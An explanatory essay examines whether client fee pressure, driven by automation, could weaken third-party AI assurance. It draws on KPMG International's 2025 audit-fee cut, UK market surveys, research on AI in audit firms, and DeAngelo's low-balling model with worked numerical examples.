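# Whether fee pressure from automation will hollow out third-party AI assurance

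## What third-party AI assurance is, who pays for it and why its price matters

Third-party AI assurance is the testing, auditing or certifying of an AI system, or of the company that developed it, by an organisation that is neither the developer nor the user. A bank's supplier might commission it to show that a lending model treats applicants fairly, or a developer might commission it to check a new model for dangerous abilities before release. The trade is young and takes much of its vocabulary and commercial structure from older kinds of checking, above all financial auditing. It has also adopted their usual client-pays model, in which the party being assessed chooses and pays the assessor.

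Much of an assessor's work is reading documents, running tests and writing up results, and software now does some of this faster and more cheaply than people do. KPMG International, the umbrella organisation of one of the largest accounting networks, has already won a lower fee for the audit of its own accounts by arguing that automation makes the work cheaper. If checking costs less, clients should pay less for it, and more of them could afford it. But clients may push fees down further than costs have fallen, and assessors may make up the difference by checking less.

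### What assessors sell

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, and an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Model testers most commonly use "AI evaluation" to mean testing what a model can do or tends to do, which is narrower than an audit.

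Developers buy model tests to find out how a model behaves, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Small specialist organisations, many of them non-profits, do much of this work for the largest developers. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff at the end of 2025. SecureBio assesses biological risks, and Apollo Research focuses on deception by models. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people, including those at government institutes, work full time on evaluating the safety of the most capable systems.

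Compliance audits check a company's conduct against a statute, a technical standard or the company's own safety policy. Accounting firms, law firms and start-ups are well suited to sell them. Accounting firms already offer a similar product, the SOC 2 report, which covers a company's security controls.

Certification bodies provide another form of assurance, a certificate stating that a company or product meets a published standard. In Britain, the national accreditation service, UKAS, checks whether these bodies are competent and impartial. One such standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how a company manages its AI systems. A company can earn this certificate by having its procedures in order, so a customer learns little from it about how any particular model behaves.

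### Who buys, and who chooses the assessor

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned the most detailed survey of the market, *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024). The survey found that specialist assurance firms sell mainly to financial services, life sciences and pharmaceutical companies, and that most users of assurance want it to limit risks to their reputation.

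Some buyers want to check a system that someone else supplies. Researchers at Imperial College London found that British defence and security bodies need a way to assess AI suppliers' claims. They also found that these bodies turn to third parties because they lack skills and resources, want independent testing and see "potential price advantages". These buyers have to use the system afterwards, so they have reason to want a thorough assessment even on a tight budget.

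A developer that commissions an assessment also has a large say in what the assessor looks at. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading AI developers, describes its members as engaging assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". That may be sensible engineering, but it lets the developer being assessed decide how deep the assessment goes. Philanthropy also pays for part of the evaluators' work.

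Demand for audits may soon come from elsewhere. In Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who now runs the auditing institute AVERI, says business customers could insist on audits before buying a model. The article also names insurers and investors as possible sources of pressure. The European Union and Illinois have passed laws that require outside audits. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain independent verification organisations, which are private assessors that a government would license. Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme with up to five of these organisations. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that developers under these frameworks would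 typically still select and pay the organisation that certifies them. Such a mandate enlarges the market, but assessors still depend on the developers they assess for work.

### The British market and the 2025 roadmap

DSIT counted 524 firms supplying AI assurance in the UK in 2024, with about 12,500 employees and £1.01 billion of gross value added, a measure of what an industry contributes to the economy. These figures overstate the size of the third-party market. Of the 524 firms, 225 were AI developers, 182 were diversified companies and 33 were adopters of AI with in-house assurance. Only 84 were specialists, up from 17 in a 2023 government study, and they accounted for £0.36 billion of the gross value added. The count excludes non-profit evaluators.

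Forecasts of the market's size vary widely. The 2024 study put the British market at £6.53 billion by 2035 if the growth of the previous five years continued. Ten months later, DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) raised the 2035 figure to £18.8 billion, assuming that barriers to AI adoption come down. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites projections for the global market as high as $276 billion by 2030. These forecasts deserve little weight, except as a sign that many people expect to make money from AI assurance.

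The roadmap is more useful as a diagnosis. DSIT identified four barriers:

- Quality. Buyers cannot tell how good the services on sale are. Certifications for competence in AI assurance exist, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them. Technical standards are unfinished, so it is unclear what an assessor should measure a system against. DSIT also cites a World Privacy Forum report in which 38% of the AI governance tools examined involved metrics that could cause harm.
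- Skills. Firms struggle to hire people who combine machine learning with law, governance and knowledge of standards, and they mostly train auditors themselves.
- Access to information. Companies hesitate to show assessors their training data, models or internal records.
- Innovation. New capabilities need new tests, and commercial incentives to invest in developing them are weak.

DSIT considered registering or certifying individual professionals, certifying the processes that assessors use, and accrediting whole firms. It preferred to begin with the professionals because it judged the market too immature for the other two. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reported that a consortium to develop the profession followed in June 2026, in partnership with BCS, the chartered institute for IT. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who want to move faster,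 argued in November 2026 that the government's AI Security Institute should help set requirements for assurance in critical infrastructure and that UKAS should certify firms that meet them.

Price is not among the four barriers. The omission matters because a buyer can use a register of qualified people to check whether an assessor's staff are able to find a problem, but not whether the client paid for enough of their time to look for one.

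### Why a careless audit can survive in the market

A clean report can mean that the system was sound or that the assessor missed the fault, and the two reports read alike. Most readers never see the work behind them. In *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (1986)|Simunic

 and Stein set out what follows for company accounts: outside readers judge an audit by something they can observe, such as the auditor's name, since the details of the examination stay undisclosed. Members of the public in DSIT's focus groups behaved in much the same way with AI, looking for familiar brands, word of mouth and kitemarks. Evaluation contracts for the most capable models are usually confidential too, and published accounts often omit the method.

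The client has mixed motives. In company audits, management is the immediate buyer. A thorough audit costs management more, takes more staff time and may uncover a problem that delays a launch or a sale. If customers only ask whether a certificate exists, management can satisfy them with the cheapest one they accept.

But clients sometimes pay extra for a stricter auditor. Simunic and Stein note that companies often move from a local accountant to a well-known national firm when they first sell shares to the public. Investors who doubt the accounts will offer less for the shares, so companies have reason to pay for credibility. Erinc found in a doctoral thesis at Bocconi University that audit clients prefer auditors that do better in inspections by the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors. But company audits are inspected by a regulator, and investors have money at stake. AI assurance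 has no comparable inspector, although Brundage and colleagues propose one.

When an audit fails, much of the loss falls on people who had no part in buying it, such as a job applicant rejected by a faulty hiring tool. Honest competitors can also lose, because a careless developer can make the same safety claims while spending less, and because one scandal can spread distrust across an industry, as happened after the contamination of Chinese milk in 2008. The client bears only part of the damage, through lawsuits and lost business, so it has reason to buy less checking than the people exposed to the system would want.

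### Audit quality as two probabilities

The standard definition of audit quality comes from the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo. For DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, it is the probability, as the market assesses it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. In symbols:

Audit quality = P(discovery) × P(reporting, given discovery)

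If an auditor has a 90% chance of finding a material problem and a 90% chance of reporting it once found, audit quality is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the auditor cuts back on testing and the chance of discovery drops to 60%, quality falls to 0.54. Quality falls by the same amount if testing is unchanged but the auditor, afraid of losing the client, reports only 60% of what it finds. An outsider sees the same missed problem in both cases, but the remedies differ. More hours or better software can raise the chance of discovery, while reporting depends on auditor independence, meaning freedom from interests or pressures that would stop an auditor reporting what it finds.

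The definition fits AI imperfectly. A "breach" might be a dangerous ability that the developer said the model lacked, or a safeguard that does not work. Where no standard exists, assessor and client can disagree about whether a finding is a problem. The definition also ignores false alarms. Some accounting researchers prefer a broader one. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring audit quality*, cite DeAngelo's definition alongside a later one by DeFond and Zhang, who refer to greater assurance that financial reporting is of high quality. DeAngelo's version is more useful for a question about fees because it separates discovering a breach from reporting it, and a squeezed fee can damage both.

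### When a lower fee means less checking

Simunic and Stein observe that an audit fee is the price per unit of auditing multiplied by the quantity of auditing. Outsiders usually see only the fee, so when it falls, they cannot tell whether the client is paying less for the same work or buying less work.

Suppose an assessor charges 100 for an engagement that costs 80 to deliver, including 70 for labour, which leaves a margin of 20. Automation then saves 14 in labour and adds 4 in software, so total costs fall to 70. If the client negotiates the fee down by 10, the assessor still earns a margin of 20 and performs the same checks.

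Now suppose the client gets 30 off. Automation covers 10 of that, and the other 20 has to come from somewhere else.

| | Before automation | Fee cut of 10 | Fee cut of 30, taken from margin | Fee cut of 30, taken from checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | 100 | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| Labour | 70 | 56 | 56 | 36 |
| New software | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Other costs | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Margin | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

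The assessor's owners can absorb the loss, and may do so for years if the old margin was unusually high. An assessor that insists on its margin will probably cut labour, the largest cost, which in the example removes more than a third of the human work left after automation. It could also run the audit at break-even and earn the 20 by selling the same client consulting or other non-audit services. The checks can then stay as they were, but the assessor has a second contract to lose if it reports bad news. In DeAngelo's terms, cutting labour threatens discovery, while selling other services threatens reporting.

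In real engagements, automation may reduce hours and still raise the chance of discovery, because software can run thousands of tests where staff once sampled a few dozen cases. A drop in hours alone is therefore weak evidence of a worse audit. AI systems also change quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, which is a reason to spend some of the savings on repeated checks. They expect automation to lower some auditing costs but never to eliminate them all.

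Fee pressure means that a client succeeds in paying less than the normal fee for an engagement of its size and risk. It may or may not do damage. Assurance is hollowing out when assessors keep issuing reports but become less likely to find problems or to report the ones they find. Low fees and short hours are grounds for suspecting this, but better evidence comes from a back-check, in which someone else repeats the assessor's work, or from faults that surface after a clean report, such as when a company restates accounts that its auditor had approved. A client that stops buying audits is a different problem, because readers can see that the report is missing.

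## KPMG International's 2025 audit: a fee cut argued from AI

Grant Thornton UK, a smaller rival of the KPMG firms, audits KPMG International's accounts. In 2025 KPMG International told Grant Thornton to pass on cost savings from AI, and threatened to find another auditor unless it agreed to a significant fee cut. This account comes from *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings*, a Financial Times report in The Irish Times that relied on people familiar with the talks. Neither firm would discuss the negotiation. According to its public accounts, filed in Britain, KPMG International paid $357,000 for the 2025 audit, 14% less than the $416,000 it paid for 2024.

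Michaela Peisger led the talks for KPMG International. She was a long-time audit partner from KPMG's German firm and had become KPMG International's chief financial officer at the start of 2025. Besides AI, KPMG International argued that its books were not especially complicated and that Grant Thornton could work more quickly because it had audited them for several years.

Grant Thornton said publicly only that its fees reflect the cost of both its people and its technology, and that pricing may change as those costs do. But its head of digital audit, Gary Jones, wrote in December 2025 that the work was becoming "faster" and "smarter", which would make it hard for the firm to deny that AI saves time. KPMG International, whose member firms have their own audit fees to protect, was more cautious in public than it had reportedly been in private. It said that AI can create efficiencies but that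 building and running the systems adds costs, and that the technology would probably have its greatest effect on audit quality.

### Other reasons for the cut

Simple books and a familiar client would justify a lower fee even if Grant Thornton used no AI. The threat to leave may have mattered more than any of the arguments. *Audit Fees Stable, But One-Third of Finance Leaders Are Questioning the Value* (2026) reports a survey of 95 finance and accounting professionals by the Financial Education & Research Foundation, an American non-profit. Organisations that had put their audit through a competitive review reported fee reductions of 25–30%, even when they kept the same auditor. The sample is small, and fewer still will have run a review. But if those figures are roughly right, 14% is a modest discount for a client that has threatened to leave.

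The 14% figure is slightly imprecise because KPMG International reports the fee in dollars but would have paid it in sterling. A bigger problem is that the hours behind the fee are not public. In the earlier worked example, automation cut an assessor's costs by 10 for every 100 of fee, so a 14% discount would take the other 4 from the auditor's margin or its checking. Grant Thornton's actual savings could have been larger than in that example, or close to nothing. The fee also doesn't show whether the audit got worse. The 2008 recession offers far more evidence on that question than a single negotiation does.

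### What AI did to audit costs before 2020

The most detailed evidence on whether the savings exist predates generative AI. Two American studies used employees' CVs to identify which audit firms had hired AI specialists, then looked at what happened to those firms' audits. Their findings are consistent on audit quality but differ on cost.

In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?*, Law and Shen (2024) set out to challenge the earlier study, which covers the 36 largest American audit firms from 2010 to 2019 and draws on more than 310,000 employee profiles. That study measures AI investment as the three-year change in the share of a firm's staff who were AI specialists. AI specialists rose from only 0.08% of staff in 2010 to 0.37% in 2019, so the study was comparing small differences. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI investment, about 0.07 percentage points, was associated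 with a 5.0% reduction in the likelihood that a client would later restate its accounts, and a 1.4% reduction for material restatements.

The same increase in investment also predicted audit fees 0.9% lower after one year and 2.1% lower after three. Accounting staff numbers were 3.6% lower after three years and 7.1% lower after four. The decline was among junior staff, whose numbers were 11.8% lower after four years, while there was no significant effect on managers or partners.

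Fees per accounting employee rose, which suggests that the firms kept some of the benefit, though they would have spent part of it on the technology. The researchers also interviewed 17 audit partners, who described the same argument that KPMG International later had with Grant Thornton. Clients expected fees to fall as auditors adopted better tools, and auditors replied that the tools were expensive and took years to make audits more efficient.

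These are correlations, and a well-run firm might hire AI specialists early and do better audits for other reasons. The researchers ruled out some alternatives by controlling for the client's size, finances and industry, and the result held when they also controlled for the audit firm's hiring of software engineers and data analysts. The client's own AI hiring made almost no difference. The link with restatements was stronger in 2014–2017 than in 2010–2013, which fits with firms using the tools more.

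Law and Shen studied more than 407,000 CVs from 648 offices of 163 firms between 2011 and 2019. They compared offices before and after they hired their first AI employee with offices that had not hired one. The offices with AI staff ended up with 4.3% more auditor jobs, mostly at junior and middle levels. Their opinions on clients' internal controls, and on whether a client could stay in business, were more accurate. Law and Shen found no evidence that the total cost of an audit fell. The 11 partners they interviewed said fees had not fallen either, which they attributed to the initial cost of AI, the continuing need to comply with audit standards, and higher pay.

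They also questioned the earlier study's staffing result, which appeared to weaken unless the statistical model included both firm size and membership of the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). These two variables are so closely related that including both can exaggerate the result. They pointed out that slower growth in auditor jobs does not mean fewer auditors.

The office-level design has its own weakness because offices may hire AI specialists when they are already growing. Law and Shen tried to address this by using the local supply of AI talent, which makes specialists easier to hire but should have little direct effect on demand for auditors, and their results held up. But both sets of interviews indicate that firms develop their AI tools centrally, so an office without a specialist may still use them. The earlier study also found that local AI hiring added almost nothing after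 accounting for firm-wide hiring. The firm-wide figures are therefore somewhat more informative about the tools' effects, but the dispute over staff numbers remains unresolved.

Both studies found better audits where firms had invested in AI, though they used different designs and different measures of poor audit quality. The evidence for lower costs is weaker. Even in the more favourable study, fees fell by about 2% over three years for a typical increase in investment, a small fraction of the cut KPMG International obtained in one year.

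Software can still save a lot of time on a single task. Law and Shen cite research in which drones and automated counting software cut an inventory count from 681 hours to 19. But few of the many tasks in an audit are as mechanical as counting stock. A firm can also move the freed staff to riskier parts of the accounts, which gives the client a better audit for the same fee.

### Generative AI and audit quality

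Both studies end in 2019, and today's tools are far more capable. ICAEW, the English accountants' institute, says in *Are businesses expecting too much of AI?* (2026) that generative AI really entered the profession only in 2025, and then tentatively. So far, the evidence on its effects is mostly opinions, inspection results and firms' descriptions of themselves.

FERF's respondents split evenly on whether AI had improved the quality of their audits. Many said processing was faster but saw little change in how much insight or challenge the auditors provided. Finance executives can judge whether an audit disrupted their staff or raised useful questions, but they cannot easily tell what it missed, so their opinions are weak evidence of how likely an audit is to find problems.

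Inspectors are better placed, because they go through the auditor's files. Their results show no general improvement as AI has spread. In Britain, 79% of the 116 audits in the latest round of inspections needed no more than limited improvements, the same as the year before, according to CPIA's *Audit quality remains strong in 2026* (2026). Worldwide, regulators found at least one problem in 35% of the audits they inspected in 2025, up from 26% in 2022, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. EY (2025), however, said its American practice expected its rate of inspection findings to fall from 28% in 2024 to below 10%, after an overhaul that included new technology. None of these figures separates the effect of AI from that of other changes, such as staffing, training and the choice of which audits to inspect.

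AI can also make the client harder to audit. Park, Wu and colleagues, in *Client AI Adoption and Auditing*, identified AI adopters from American companies' annual filings from 2010 to 2022 and found no systematic change in their audit fees, a result that reflected two opposing effects. Companies that used AI in internal processes paid lower fees. Companies that built AI into their products drew more scrutiny and later restated their accounts more often, though without more material misstatements, which the researchers took as a sign that auditors were catching more errors. A discount based only on the auditor's use of AI would leave out the extra work that the client's AI can create.

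Audit firms could settle some of this by measuring how their own tools affect audit quality. In June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates company audit in Britain, published a review of how the six largest firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) approve automated tools for use in audits. All six tested whether a tool worked as intended before releasing it, but the FRC found "no formal monitoring" of the tools' effect on audit quality afterwards. Where firms did monitor tools, they mostly counted how many audit teams used the more popular ones, typically for licensing purposes.

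The FRC asked the six firms, including KPMG's British firm, for this information in the spring of 2024, when they used generative AI only for assistants such as chatbots. They may have improved since, and the regulator encouraged them to set policies or metrics for evaluating the tools. The finding is still a problem for both sides of the KPMG negotiation, because a firm that does not measure how a tool affects quality cannot show that a cheaper audit is as good as the old one or that an unchanged fee buys a better one.

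In March 2026, the FRC issued guidance on generative and agentic AI (software that carries out several steps by itself), which ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements* describes as the first from any audit regulator. DataSnipper, which sells audit software, reported that the FRC planned to review later in 2026 how the eight largest British firms use generative AI.

### Average fees are still rising

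Average fees were still rising in 2025, which suggests that clients were not widely winning large discounts by invoking AI. According to the Irish Times report, a European survey in November 2025 by Ideagen, a company that tracks audit disclosures, found that average fees had risen over the previous year in every country but one. In the United States, Ideagen's *Audit fee trends 2026* (2026) puts average total fees per company at $3.36 million in the 2025 financial year, up 7% from $3.14 million and the fourth annual increase in a row.

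British firms' income supports the same conclusion. The FRC's *Audit market and competition developments* (2025) reports that audit income at the largest firms grew in 2024 by between 5% (KPMG) and 17% (RSM), though a firm can earn more by winning clients as well as by raising fees.

These averages can rise even when no company's fee does, if small companies leave the sample. Ideagen notes that American fees now fall on fewer, larger companies. FERF looked at about 470 of the large companies in the S&P 500, found a median fee of $7.96 million for 2024, and described fees as broadly stable. Wages and new accounting rules can also push fees up while software saves hours, so rising fees don't rule out real savings. But they do show that, through 2025, discounts like KPMG International's were too rare or too small to pull the average down.

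### Insights as a way to win other work

AI makes it easier for an auditor to offset a lower fee by selling the client other services, because software that checks all of a company's transactions for errors will also find late-paying customers, overpriced suppliers and other things managers would like to know about.

On 16 November 2026, after auditors asked for help, the FRC issued guidance on passing AI-derived insights to clients and giving clients access to the technology. Hodge (2026), in *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights*, summarised it as a warning not to overhype AI to sell clients additional services. Wraight (2026), in *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights*, lists the FRC's four threats to independence: management, self-review, self-interest and familiarity. Self-interest is the most relevant to fees.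 The FRC considers that threat greater when an insight comes from new or proprietary technology that the client may lack, because the auditor may appear to be demonstrating the product as a "basis for winning future work". Regularly offering insights on unrelated subjects can also make an auditor look too close to management.

Auditors must report some matters, such as weaknesses in a client's internal controls, and the FRC does not treat those reports as non-audit services. It sees more risk when an insight comes from work that was not part of the audit, according to Umesh (2026) in *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*. The guidance only explains existing rules, so its effect will depend on the limits that Britain and other countries already place on non-audit services. Nothing in the published accounts of the KPMG negotiation suggests that Grant Thornton made up for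 its lower fee by selling KPMG International anything else.

### A fair share, or a discount before the savings

KPMG International's demand can be read as a client asking for its share of a real gain. Auditors advertise AI as faster, but most clients have seen no reduction in fees. John Minnich, who led the FERF survey, thinks it is fair for finance chiefs to ask "where are those savings going?" Consulting clients ask it too. In The Irish Times' *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients*, Greg Meyers, the chief digital and technology officer of the drugmaker Bristol Myers Squibb, accepts that AI may widen advisers' profit margins "as long as we get to participate in the downside". But a poor audit can go unnoticed for years, while a company that pays too little for IT support finds out when its systems fail.

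Other clients seem to be demanding savings that nobody has measured. ICAEW reports that a prospective client told a partner at a mid-tier firm that its junior hours were too high and that it was not using AI enough, and wanted both the hours and the fee cut. The partner thought businesses' expectations had been influenced by news that the Big Four had cut their graduate intakes by 6% to 29% in 2025. The partner also thought that AI makes juniors more efficient, but that "the tools just aren't good enough at present" to replace them. This demand is more worrying than KPMG International's, which left the auditor to decide how to absorb a lower fee, because a client that also sets the hours is deciding how thoroughly its own accounts are checked.

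Auditors disagree about how AI should affect their fees. In an article by Anders for CPA Australia's magazine, Angela Hecimovic of the University of Sydney, a former auditor who has interviewed auditors about AI, says some think they could charge more because AI lets them find things they previously missed, such as fraud, while others are hesitant. She doubts that clients understand where their auditors use AI, and expects more clients to ask for savings once they see that the work takes less labour.

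The first reading fits KPMG International somewhat better. Its books were reportedly simple, a former audit partner led the talks, and the discount was smaller than those FERF's respondents got from competitive reviews. But it justified the fee cut by what AI should save, at a time when the largest British firms had no formal measure of how their tools affected audit quality. A client that wanted only its fair share of the savings could ask the auditor which tasks now take fewer hours, what the software does instead, and how the firm knows that the software catches as much as before.

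## Low-balling in American company audits: the theory and the disputed evidence

KPMG International could demand a lower fee because another auditor might have offered one. Until 1972, the ethics code of the American accountants' institute, the AICPA, banned competitive bids as unprofessional and contrary to the public interest. On 1 June 1972 the Department of Justice (1972) sued the institute, alleging that it had eliminated price competition among its roughly 74,000 members, and proposed a settlement the same day. The final judgment in July voided the rule and, according to the text published by the Department of Justice, barred the institute from stopping members who wanted to quote prices.

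*Could Accounting Have Saved itself from the Antitrust Laws?* (Doron, 2022) recounts that critics have often blamed this and later antitrust investigations for making audit firms put growth and profit ahead of quality. Doron has some sympathy with these critics and concludes that the government understood the audit profession poorly. A particular worry was low-balling, in which an auditor bids below cost for a first engagement and expects to recover the loss in later years.

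### What the Cohen Commission feared

By then the AICPA had set up the Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities, known as the Cohen Commission after its chairman, Manuel Cohen. Its *Report, Conclusions, and Recommendations* (1978) describes firms guaranteeing fees for several years, renegotiating after a rival's bid, and setting billing rates as much as 50% below normal.

The commission also surveyed current and former audit staff. Of those still in public practice, 58% had signed off on audit steps they had not performed and that no other step made up for. They most often blamed pressure to stay within the budget. Some 56% of those still in the profession thought the fees clients negotiated had too much influence on audit programmes and time budgets. About half had worked hours they did not record, which made the next year's budget too low as well.

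These answers show that auditors were cutting corners, but not that low fees were the reason. The commission twice tried to study how firms set their fees but could not get the information. In its review of legal cases, it found that time pressure was a serious problem but could not trace any failure to a time budget.

The commission's explanation for low bids is still useful. New offices and industry specialists cost roughly the same however many clients they serve. A firm that has already paid for them gains from any client whose fee exceeds the extra cost of auditing that client, so it has reason to bid down towards that cost. Audit software has the same cost structure, so a firm that replaces staff hours with software will have more reason to bid this way.

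The Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities compared low first-year fees to unpaid bills. The AICPA already held that an auditor was not independent if the client still owed it the previous year's fee, because the auditor then had a stake in the client's financial success. The commission thought an auditor waiting to recover an early loss was in the same position. It asked the AICPA's ethics division to consider the problem, but otherwise opposed regulating how firms set prices.

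### How a first-year loss can pay

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation*, showed that auditors could bid below cost even if none of them intended to do a poor audit or give the client an easy ride. Chu, Simunic and colleagues (2014), in *Transaction Costs and Competition among Audit Firms in Local Markets*, set out the model, which has four ingredients:

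- A is the yearly cost of auditing a client that the auditor already knows.
- K is the auditor's extra start-up cost in the first year, when it has to learn the client's business, records and controls and judge how far to trust its managers.
- S is the client's own cost of changing auditors, such as comparing bids and explaining its systems to a new team.
- r is the interest rate, used to convert later income into its value today.

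In the model, all auditors do equally good work at the same cost, and they compete until none expects more than a normal return. An engagement continues indefinitely unless the client leaves.

Call the first-year fee F₁ and the fee in every later year F. A client that stays with its auditor pays F this year. If it leaves, it pays a rival's first-year fee plus the cost of switching. From next year it pays F either way. The most the incumbent can charge without losing the client is therefore:

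F = F₁ + S

Rival bidders cut the first fee until the loss in year one exactly offsets the profits afterwards. A profit of F − A every year, for ever, is worth (F − A)/r today, so:

A + K − F₁ = (F − A)/r

Substituting F − S for F₁ and solving gives:

F = A + r(K + S)/(1 + r)

F₁ = F − S

First-year loss = (K + S)/(1 + r)

Suppose the yearly cost is 100, the start-up cost 30, the switching cost 10 and the interest rate 10%. The auditor bids 93.6 for the first audit, which costs it 130, so it loses 36.4. From the second year it charges 103.6 for work that costs 100. The extra 3.6 is a quasi-rent, the amount by which an incumbent auditor's yearly fee exceeds the cost it would avoid by dropping the client. At 10% interest, 3.6 a year for ever is worth 36.4 today, so the auditor breaks even over the whole engagement.

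The yearly quasi-rent also limits how large a fee cut an established client can get. If the client demands a cut of more than 3.6, about 3.5% of the fee, the auditor does better to drop the client unless it can lower its costs or do less work. KPMG International got a 14% cut. The example's numbers are invented and real margins may be much wider, but in a market as competitive as DeAngelo's, the auditor would have to cover most of a 14% cut by lowering its costs or doing less work.

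### Low-balling and independence

DeAngelo thought regulators had reversed cause and effect when they feared that an auditor with a loss to recover would be lenient to keep the client. By the second year the 36.4 has been lost whatever the auditor reports, so it should not affect the decision. The auditor's reason to please the client is the 3.6 a year it still hopes to earn, which it can earn because changing auditors is costly. Bidders low-ball because they expect these quasi-rents and compete for them.

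A ban on below-cost bids could backfire in this model. If every new auditor had to charge the full 130 for its first year, switching would cost a client 140, including the client's own costs. The incumbent could then charge up to 140 for work costing 100, and would have far more to lose by reporting bad news.

DeAngelo also argued that an auditor's other clients act as a bond for its honesty. Suppose an auditor has 100 clients like the one above. Hiding a problem to keep one client protects future income worth 36.4, but if the problem is exposed and the other 99 clients leave, the auditor loses about 3,600. Hiding it makes financial sense only if the auditor believes the chance of exposure is below about 1%. An auditor with two clients has a bond of only 36.4, which is why DeAngelo expected larger firms to be more independent.

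This argument defends auditors' reporting of problems but barely addresses their discovery of them, the other half of DeAngelo's definition of audit quality. The model assumes that the auditor spends the full 130 in year one. A manager with a fee of 93.6 may set a tighter budget, and the staff may respond as the Cohen Commission's respondents did. A former chief accountant of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) told Congress that low first-year fees did harm first-year audits.

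### The model with automation

Suppose automation reduces the yearly cost from 100 to 60 and the start-up cost from 30 to 10, perhaps because software can read a new client's records in days. The client's switching cost stays at 10. The first-year loss then halves to 18.2, and the value of keeping the client also halves.

Automation could also make changing auditors harder. An assessor might have to connect its software to the client's systems, translate the client's data and build tests that work nowhere else. The client's engineers would have to help with this work, and help again if the client changed assessors. The last column of the table shows the results if this raises the start-up cost to 40 and the switching cost to 20.

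| | Before automation | Automation with easy set-up | Automation with costly integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost (A) | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Start-up cost (K) | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Client's switching cost (S) | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| First-year fee | 93.6 | 51.8 | 45.5 |
| Later yearly fee | 103.6 | 61.8 | 65.5 |
| First-year loss | 36.4 | 18.2 | 54.5 |
| Yearly quasi-rent | 3.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 |

When integration is costly, the first-year fee is the lowest of the three, even though the auditor has the most to lose if the client leaves. A buyer who looked only at the first-year fee would think this was the cheapest audit.

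The yearly cost does not affect the size of the loss. If automation cut the yearly cost to 60 and left the other two costs unchanged, the first-year loss would still be 36.4, but on a much smaller fee. The effect on independence depends on whether automation makes it easier to take on a new client, and a tool that only speeds up repeat audits does not.

Easy set-up gives the auditor less reason to protect any one client, but it also shrinks the bond. For the auditor with 100 clients, the income at stake from one client falls to 18.2 and the bond falls to 1,800. Because the two fall in proportion, hiding a problem is still profitable only if the chance of exposure is below about 1%.

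That changes if the auditor also expects to earn 100, in today's money, from consulting for the client whose problem it has found. Before automation, it would be protecting 136.4 by hiding the problem and risking a bond of 3,600, so hiding it would be profitable if the chance of exposure was below 3.8%. After automation with easy set-up, it would be protecting 118.2 and risking a bond of 1,800, which raises the threshold to 6.6%. Limiting what else auditors sell to their clients therefore becomes more important as audits get cheaper.

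### Objections to the model

Simunic and Stein doubted that the model described real auditors. It depends on audit costs falling significantly as an auditor gets to know a client, which nobody had demonstrated by 1986. A study of Australian fees had found no low-balling. DeAngelo had also assumed no uncertainty when working out the bidding, and Simunic and Stein pointed out that bidding below cost might not be the best strategy for an auditor unsure about the future.

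They also thought the bond would weaken over time, as auditors recovered their first-year losses. Auditors and clients stayed together for about 20 years on average, so many engagements would be well advanced at any given moment. This objection depends on the engagement ending. In DeAngelo's version it never does, so 3.6 a year is always worth 36.4. An auditor that expects only ten more years has about 22 at stake.

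Simunic and Stein's criticism of the bond's size is more damaging. DeAngelo assumed that an auditor caught cheating would lose all its other clients, an assumption they called extreme. If only a tenth of those clients left, the bond in the first example would fall from 3,600 to about 360, and hiding a problem would pay whenever the chance of exposure was below 10%.

Simunic and Stein believed that company auditors had a stronger reason to be honest, because an auditor who conceals a known material error commits fraud and may go to prison or lose their licence. They expected these penalties to outweigh any concern with future fees, so that deliberate misreporting would be about as rare in small audit firms as in large ones. They thought auditors differed more in how well they found errors and judged ambiguous cases. Their argument is less reassuring for AI assurance, where assessors often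 have no licence to lose and unfinished standards leave more cases ambiguous.

Some later evidence supports the model's account of established clients. Chu and colleagues examined the audit fees that American public companies paid from 2000 to 2011, comparing companies in the same industry and metropolitan area. Clients paid their existing auditor more when fewer local audit firms were large enough to serve them efficiently. This is consistent with auditors charging more when clients find it hard to leave. But Chu and colleagues inferred the difficulty of leaving from the relative sizes of clients and audit firms, and they knew of no research that had measured start-up and switching costs directly.

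### First-year discounts and part-year fees

Barua, Lennox and Raghunandan (2020), in *Are audit fees discounted in initial year audit engagements?*, showed that much of the first-year discount reported in American studies could come from the way companies disclose fees. For decades the discount had looked like one of the best-established facts in audit research. Of the 34 American studies they reviewed, published between 2011 and 2018, 27 reported a statistically significant discount.

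An American company's yearly audit fee includes its auditor's reviews of the quarterly accounts. Suppose a company replaces its auditor in September, after the old auditor has reviewed the first two quarters. The new auditor reviews the third quarter and audits the full year, so it does most but not all of the year's work. The SEC requires the company to disclose only the fee of the auditor that signs the year-end opinion. A researcher who compares that fee with another company's full-year fee will see a discount even if both auditors charge the same prices.

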